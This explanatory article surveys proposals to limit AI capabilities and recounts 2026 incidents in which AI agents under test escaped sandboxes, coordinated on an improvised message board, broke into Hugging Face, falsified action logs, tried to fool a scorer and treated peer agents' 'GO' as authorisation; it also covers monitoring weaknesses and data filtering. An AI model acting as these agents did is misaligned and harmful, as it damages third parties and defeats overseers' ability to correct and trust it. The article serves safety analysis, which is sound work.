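# Limiting what AI models can do: proposals and measures against rogue AI

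## What it means to limit an AI model's abilities

Limiting an AI model's abilities means deliberately leaving it less capable than its developer could have made it, or giving it fewer ways to use its abilities. Some researchers, companies and lawmakers propose such limits as a precaution against AI systems that act against their operators' instructions, reasoning that a system that can do less can also do less damage. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. These models learn from very large amounts of text and other data, and can then write, program and answer questions across many subjects. Developers increasingly set them up as agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little human input, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. When an agent goes wrong, it has usually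 already acted by the time anyone checks, whereas a chatbot only produces a bad answer for someone to read.

### Rogue AI, loss of control and misuse

A rogue AI is a system that acts outside its operators' instructions in ways they cannot readily stop or correct. Loss of control is the wider situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Experts differ on how strictly to define it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses a broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came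 Together in 2026*, requiring only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. An incident in which agents operated outside human control for a few days before engineers contained them could count as loss of control under the panel's definition but would not under the stricter one.

Bengio and colleagues also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. Limiting a model's abilities does little to prevent this, because people themselves hand over the decisions.

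Misuse is a different problem from rogue AI, because a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, for instance to write malware, and the system does what its user asked. A measure can therefore work well against one problem and hardly affect the other. Checking who a developer's customers are keeps some criminals out but does nothing about a model that misbehaves on the developer's own servers. Cutting a model off from the internet during tests restricts a rogue agent, but a thief who copies the model's parameters can connect the copy to anything. A model that lacks an ability altogether can't use it in either case, which is much of the appeal of removing abilities outright. The two problems can also overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less of it, and that attackers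 can hide instructions in a web page or database that turn an agent against its own user (prompt injection).

The UN panel's brief on the incidents of 2026, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes plain error from what researchers call misalignment, in which a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. Making a system more competent usually helps when it gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge, but can make matters worse when it is misaligned, because it also gets better at planning for the wrong goal. The case for limiting ability, rather than just building better models, rests on this distinction.

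### Capability, propensity, affordance and permission

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its email and accounts. The agent reads incoming invoices, writes to suppliers and pays what the company owes.

The capabilities of an AI agent that handles a company's invoices are what the underlying model can do under favourable conditions, whether or not it usually does it. The model may well be able to write to the bank in the finance director's style, convincingly enough for the bank to release a payment, though it has never written such a letter. The agent's propensities are what it tends to do in ordinary use. When an invoice falls due and the manager who must approve it is on holiday, for example, the agent might tend to wait, ask somebody else, or forge the approval. Its affordances are the means of acting that its surroundings give it, such as the mailbox, the login to the accounting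 software, and the internet connection. Its permissions are the actions the company has authorised, such as paying approved suppliers up to $500 an invoice.

An agent's affordances can easily exceed its permissions. A busy IT department may give the agent a bookkeeper's old login, which can pay any sum to anyone, and write the $500 limit only in the agent's instructions. The agent is then able to make payments above $500 that it isn't permitted to make, and only the model's propensity to follow instructions prevents them. If the department had asked the bank to refuse payments above $500 from that login, the limit would hold regardless of the model's propensities.

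Bengio and colleagues use "access" to mean roughly the same thing as "affordance", and they also consider the criticality of the systems an AI interacts with, since a mistake does more harm in a power grid than in one firm's ledger. They say loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity, all at the same time. Alignment, the research field that tries to make models behave as people intend, addresses propensity, while limits address capability and the environment.

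Developers cannot fully predict what a training process will instil, which is one reason not to rely on alignment alone. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to the place rather than to the coin, which the researchers could not have detected from its perfect record in training. Similarly, an accounts agent could learn to clear the queue of invoices rather than to pay only honest ones, if every invoice it paid in training was honest.

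### Where a limit can go

Developers build a model in stages and can limit its abilities at any of them. The earliest stage is collecting training data, when a developer can filter out documents that explain, for example, how to break into a payment system. Filtering suits knowledge contained in identifiable documents. It is harder to tell which documents to remove to keep a model from learning to plan or persuade.

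A limit can also apply to the scale of the first and largest round of training, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The usual measure of this scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A cap on training compute limits harmless abilities, such as reading invoices, along with dangerous ones, such as forging approvals. It can also miss gains in ability, which Bengio and colleagues found increasingly come from later training and from letting a model compute for longer during use. A developer can train a model cheaply on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation, which spreads advanced abilities to groups that could never have paid for the original training.

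Later training refines the raw model with selected examples and rewards for the outputs the developer wants. At this stage, the developer can try to make the model forget a skill, leave out training that would improve one, or teach the model to refuse certain requests. Refusal training mostly changes the model's propensity to comply and leaves its capability largely unchanged, which helps explain why users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

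Once training ends, the developer can withhold the model, sell access to it through its own servers, or publish its parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone can then run or alter. Nobody can recall the published copies, and anyone who has one can run it unmonitored and remove its safeguards more easily than someone who only has access through the developer's servers.

Whoever deploys the model chooses its tools and permissions. The company in the example could give its agent read-only access to the bank account and leave payments to a person. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts least privilege, the rule that an agent gets no more access than its task needs, first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Such a restriction is easy to apply and reverse, but it applies to only one deployment. Another company may give the same model, with the same capabilities,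 full access to its bank account.

Limits on releasing a model don't restrict how its developer uses it in-house, and outsiders see little of that use. In July 2026, for example, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, would also most likely begin in-house. In its full form, it would happen without human involvement.

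A developer or a government can limit only some models by setting a capability threshold, a stated level of ability. If a model reaches it, new safeguards or a halt become mandatory. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, typically in this if-then form. Thresholds depend on accurate tests, but in some experiments models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions on their use.

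Much depends on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why, including from its written reasoning. In one safety evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote before answering that the task might be a test of alignment, and raised the possibility of sabotaging its own performance to get deployed. Evaluators knew this because the model had written it down. Developers can lose this evidence if they penalise such behaviour in training, because the model can end up producing outputs that evade the monitoring.

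### The abilities that matter for loss of control

Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant abilities, without claiming that the list is complete. They define each ability by what a system observably does, so the list does not assume that AI systems are conscious.

| Ability | Meaning | In the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Making and carrying out plans without supervision, delegating, using many tools, and reaching near and distant goals despite obstacles | Closes the month's books alone, and emails a contractor when a form needs a signature |
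| Deception | Systematically giving others false beliefs, including about the system's own aims and actions | Reports a supplier as paid when the money went elsewhere |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting what people believe, want and will conclude | Works out which manager approves payments without reading them |
| Situational awareness | Obtaining and using information about itself, how people can modify it, or where it is running | Recognises a dummy invoice as a test |
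| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring, or switching it off | Deletes the log entries that the auditors rely on |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to act in some way or to believe something | Talks the bookkeeper into raising its payment ceiling |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making or keeping copies or variants of itself | Rents a server on the company card and copies itself there |

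The company would pay extra for an agent with several of these abilities. An agent that cannot plan, or cannot guess what an annoyed supplier wants to hear, would manage the mailbox poorly. An accounts department has far fewer honest uses for an agent that can delete logs or copy itself to rented servers, so the company would lose little by limiting those abilities, provided that somebody can remove them without damaging the programming and planning skills they are built from.

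Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of late 2025 showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In laboratory studies, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and parameters to new servers. These results are decent evidence of capability but weaker evidence of propensity, because an instruction to succeed at all costs partly encourages the behaviour. Agents also lost track of their progress on long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud computing providers require. Loss of control would require a system to combine several of these abilities over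 long periods outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not do this, but noted that the length of task an agent could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

That assessment came out in February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the incidents of the following summer. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired it, also co-chairs the UN panel. In September he said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". His statement is compatible with the assessment because people did stop the agents, so nothing had happened that meets the stricter definition of loss of control. But the finding that systems lack the necessary abilities describes models that developers have since replaced,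 and it cannot be assumed to apply to their successors.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some of those whom Bengio and colleagues survey think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think catastrophe is implausible, either because AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. After the summer, Bengio told AFP in an interview that humanity is "losing control" of AI (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). The panel he co-chairs is more guarded. Its summary page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. According to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, the panel warns only, in its preliminary report,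 that "there are no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions.

The summer's events count against the sceptics' argument that monitoring will catch trouble early, since the panel found failures of monitoring, response and network isolation. The events are much less informative about whether any system could resist a determined effort to shut it down. People's views on that question also affect which limits they think are worthwhile. Those who expect monitoring to work once companies take it seriously will want tight permissions and good logs, while those who expect future systems to plan around the monitors will want those systems not to be built.

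### Capability control before the present models

The idea of limiting what an AI can do and the main objection to it are both older than today's AI systems. In *The coming technological singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being held under house arrest by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. He argued that, over the years, the prisoner would come up with helpful advice that also happened to set him free. Others looked for ways to confine an AI that might work. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined an "oracle", an AI confined to answering questions.

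In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of keeping a superintelligent machine safe into capability control, which restricts what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. This division is similar to the one between capability and propensity. His methods of capability control were boxing (restricting the channels through which the system can affect the world), incentives to cooperate, stunting (restricting its mental faculties or its information), and tripwires that shut it down at signs of danger.

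Bostrom regarded these limits as a temporary supplement to getting the AI's motivation right. The people who design the barriers make mistakes, and a more intelligent system is better at finding them, so the barriers become weaker as the system becomes more dangerous. Even an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, could slant its answers to serve its own agenda. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agreed. He claimed only that this would reduce the risk a little.

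His objection applies most strongly to boxes, where a capable system has time to study the barrier that contains it. It applies less to limits that keep a model from becoming capable enough to defeat its barriers. Bostrom saw a separate problem with stunting. A system stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is just another piece of ordinary software. Companies that want an agent to run their accounts need a system between these extremes. Bengio and colleagues say there isn't yet enough evidence to determine how capable a model must be before it is likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be compulsory.

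## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their isolated test computers and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI told these agents to attack another company, whereas researchers had partly encouraged the misbehaviour in the earlier laboratory studies. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have since published detailed accounts.

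### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the instructions clearly allowed agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.) Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the target programs the specified flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by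 any of the company's models.

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

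In its longer technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to ordinary training two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent was told to complete a spreadsheet using online documents, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent worked on it for a long time and tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent, which needed a missing protein database file, left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet.

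One team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the internet access around that time, but the people who later led the security response did not know of the board or see why it mattered. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the message board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

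The agents had a new board within about a day. One of them had spent seven hours discovering that its task was impossible, and posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. On 9 July an agent with a large computing budget began assigning work to hundreds of others, and on 10 July one found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. The break-in started early on 11 July, and by that afternoon about 700 of the agents on the board were taking part. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, read a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

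Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why but suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

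Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI's staff finally discovered them that day through a security alert. The staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it found one more version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

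### What the agents were after

Any statement about what these agents wanted or believed is based on what they wrote while working. OpenAI gave the investigators the written reasoning and actions from about 1,300 runs.

Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the specified flaw. They held back from submitting it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and disqualify a flag obtained the wrong way. They then put most of their joint effort into finding a way to fool this scorer. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers.

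OpenAI gives more weight to simple cheating, in which agents search online for solutions, though it too found that concerns about the scorer kept agents going after they had the flag. The difference matters for prevention. An agent that is only looking for the answers has no reason to continue once it has them, but these agents had the answers on the first night and broke into another company three days later. They were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted the flags at once and passed.

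Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously while exploring what it could do. That fits the other evidence about motive, but the agents' reasoning also shows that many recognised the attack as unethical or outside their task and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, over 90% took part. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

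To help the others, some agents with little computing budget left also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might produce useful information for the board. This is hard to explain if each agent was only maximising its own score. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents had learned to cooperate in training meant for authorised teams, and then also cooperated with agents they were not authorised to work with.

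At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified a few entries in what looked like small trials. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but a person who relied on the same record would also have been misled. The agents made no comparable effort to disguise their written reasoning, and much of what is known about the incident comes from that reasoning.

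The investigation had several limitations. OpenAI chose the period, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential material from the published text. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. There was also too much material for the investigators to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, which may have made the behaviour look more innocent than it was. METR has asked for deeper investigations after such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause, and could take weeks or months.

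### Breaches at Anthropic and Meta, and another at OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to review their own past tests. On 30 July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that the breaches went back as far as April, before the attack on Hugging Face. In early August Meta reported a similar case, in which a model found ways round another company's digital security.

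Anthropic and Meta did not know about these breaches until they went looking, as The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* notes. The number of known incidents therefore depends as much on how hard companies have searched as on how often agents misbehave. OpenAI's search found many more. By late October it had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That figure covers incidents of any severity, so it is not a count of break-ins.

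OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, after it had tightened its controls. This time the agent was in a training run, and it got past its internet restrictions far enough to communicate with an outside chatbot (outlined in CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*). OpenAI blamed a configuration error and said it had contained the incident. The harm was much smaller than in July, but the escape suggests that the August repairs were not enough.

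### What the companies did next

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause applied to the latest models it intended to release and covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for the outputs its developer wants. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune (2026) reported, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company attributed the pause partly to the break-in and partly to the possibility that Astra, the model it was about to release, had reached the highest danger level for hacking ability in its safety framework.

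The September pause was wider. OpenAI stopped other training, testing and internal use of its most capable models wherever they had tools, and it shelved the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has ended the pause. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, and announced this on 23 October. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted hacking tests with outside evaluators and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer. These interruptions were shorter than some of the investigations METR has in mind, so the companies restarted without the kind of outside finding on causes that METR wants.

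Most of the lasting changes were to the environments in which OpenAI's agents work. In the first days after the discovery, the company cut its research sandboxes off from outside networks. It then built sandboxes and network controls designed so that breaching one barrier would not be enough for an agent to reach the internet. When training resumed in October, the company barred internet access. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and changed its training rewards to teach models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

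OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and the staff who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A pause within an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents needed up to 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters, but faster agents might do this in less than an hour.

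OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably somewhat generous, because the company tested the monitors on the same incident it had improved them to catch. An alert also does little good if nobody acts on it, as happened on 27 June, so the new rules on who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it may matter as much as the monitors.

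OpenAI separately tested how much its ordinary product safeguards would have helped. When its models ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, so a few may still misbehave despite that reduction, and those few can recruit others. In July, a single request for help was enough to start a message board.

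OpenAI has also called for safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies have more often considered safety in connection with release, but the July incident is a good reason to start earlier. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised contact between agents became more common during a training run that fed into the research model. A safety case for releasing that model would not have addressed the problem, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

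### Early loss of control, or learned tactics and poor security

Some of the people closest to the incident see it as an early loss of control. One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot and says it might be the last. OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that the agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within six to twelve months if safeguards don't keep up.

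The facts partly support this. Hundreds of agents pursued an aim that no person had given them, knew it was out of bounds, rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it, and went on for days without OpenAI's security team understanding what they were doing. There is much less evidence of anything like a bid for power. The agents got in one another's way and spent days trying to fool a scorer that wasn't there. When Hugging Face cut them off, some waited for access to come back, and one posted a notice that its credential had stopped working. None of this shows how a more competent group would respond, and Amodei's date for a takeover of the internet is a guess about future models that the July evidence can't confirm.

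An essay in Breakthrough Journal takes the opposite view, finding little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The essay, which claims no special expertise in AI, argues that training had taught the models to cheat and cover it up by rewarding cheating that nobody caught. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets in a badly secured sandbox, with the usual safeguards off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports the charge of poor security, reporting that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. Other sceptics suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products' power or to attract regulation that suits them.

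The essay's account of the causes is largely right, and OpenAI's own findings support it. It is less convincing when it plays down the risk by arguing that every prominent incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits. The first attempt to get online that OpenAI describes, on 8 May, came from an agent in ordinary training that had a spreadsheet to fill in. The September escape also happened in training. A learned behaviour is also not necessarily easy to stop. A model that has learned to cheat, hide the evidence and enlist others has a harmful propensity in the sense that matters here, whether or not it has anything resembling a will.

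The essay's reading supports better isolation, constant monitoring of internal tests, removing impossible tasks, and training that stops rewarding undetected cheating. It gives little reason to limit a model's abilities. Amodei's reading supports the same repairs but implies that they are insufficient, because more capable agents will find weaknesses faster than people can fix them. It therefore also supports slower growth in capability, outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and safety cases before training.

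Some narrower limits make sense on either view. OpenAI found that the agents using by far the most computing power on reasoning were the main drivers of the incident, and Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Smaller budgets and fewer agents running side by side would have restricted both the heavy reasoning and the group work without making the model itself less capable. A developer could also put less emphasis on persistence and teamwork in training, but that would be a bigger sacrifice because customers want both in an agent that does long jobs.

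During the September pause, OpenAI ran the best test so far of whether repairs can keep up, setting teams of agents to break out of the newly strengthened environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out hidden routes that are difficult to exploit. In October METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found one such weakness, which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the repairs.

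## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release

OpenAI's repairs after the summer mostly changed the environment its agents work in. A developer can also change the model itself, so that it lacks certain dangerous knowledge wherever it runs. Data filtering removes documents containing that knowledge before training, while unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses a skill or body of knowledge. Researchers have worked on both methods mainly to prevent misuse, especially to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Most of the evidence comes from that work and applies only partly to agents that misbehave on their own.

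### How the two methods work

Filtering applies to pretraining, the first and largest round of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The developer chooses a subject the model should not learn and gathers example documents on it, along with harmless ones on neighbouring subjects. It uses these to train a classifier, a small model that scores how likely a document is to contain the unwanted material. The developer then scores the collection, removes the documents above a chosen threshold and trains the model from scratch on the rest. A stricter threshold removes more of the dangerous documents but also more harmless ones, such as a textbook chapter on how viruses enter cells.

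Unlearning starts with a trained model and two sets of text, one for the model to forget and one for it to retain. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the model's parameters to make it worse at predicting the first set, the reverse of ordinary training. Other methods change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that unwanted text produces activations close to a random pattern, while other text still produces the usual ones. Circuit breaking pushes the activations for unwanted text away from their original direction, scrambling the information the rest of the model would need to give a useful answer.

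Unlearning is cheaper because the developer can apply it to a model it already has. But it tends to be easy to reverse by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of chosen text. Anyone who holds the parameters can do this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers had consistently undone existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each step being one small adjustment of the parameters. A likely explanation is that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the model and only blocks the usual routes to it.

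### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wanted to know whether a model that had never learned something would be harder to retrain than one that had learned and then unlearned it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and left documents related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them.

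Their full filter had two stages, a keyword search and a classifier. They used a language model to extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. Over 90% of the documents being filtered contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest went to the classifier, which had been trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell worrying documents from ordinary biology. Because the classifier checked only these remaining documents, it used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

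The team used the classifier only for the weaker of two filtered versions, in the last 50 billion tokens of training, which contained more scientific and instructional text. Everywhere else, they removed every document that the keyword search had flagged. This removed about 8% of the stronger version's documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the last. Many of the removed documents must have been harmless.

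To test the models, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, which covers facts related to weapons work but not dangerous in themselves. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking.

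Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. The models were small by current standards, however, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one got half of the public WMDP-Bio questions right. None had the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot or agent, so the experiment could not show whether filtering affects how well an agent works.

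The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as those protected only by circuit breaking or similar methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough to break down circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

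Filtering was a poor safeguard when the prompt supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. Given the abstracts, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one, because they could still read and reason about facts they hadn't learned. Models with circuit breaking often failed to use the abstract even when it contained the answer, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no combination of methods worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

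The team also tried to go beyond filtering by adding deliberately false documents about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn later. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### How well the knowledge stays out

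Anthropic ran a similar experiment in the same month, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reduced a model's score on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities. Because guessing gives 25%, they describe the result as a one-third reduction in what the model knew. The change is still small, and the model knew little about the subject to begin with.

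Chen and colleagues also compared filters. The classifier that did best on labelled test documents was a large model given a written definition of harmful content. But when they used it to recheck documents that another classifier had flagged, the filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. They think real training documents may differ too much from the artificial ones used to test the classifiers. If so, developers cannot rely on a classifier's test accuracy to predict whether filtering will work, and have to train a model to find out.

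Filtering can also remove individual tokens rather than whole documents, so that a news report with two sentences about a disease would lose only those sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could train, up to 1.8 billion parameters, are too weak to show dangerous abilities. One filtered model, when asked about bone cysts, described them as a type of bacteria. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

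The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would be of little use in the most advanced ones. Rathi and Radford also found that a model with this kind of gap in its knowledge is easier to train to refuse questions. After some training, it declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without declining ordinary questions more often. A model whose training data was filtered by document learned to refuse less well, declining ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

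Stephen Casper, who co-led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Later work makes this claim look too strong. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attacker who already has a suitable dataset could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 in computing.

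Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom also work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a virus, and developers often publish the models' parameters. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins, which made them worse at predictions about viruses and left other predictions almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability. Larger models took more computing to fine-tune, but even the largest cost only about $80.

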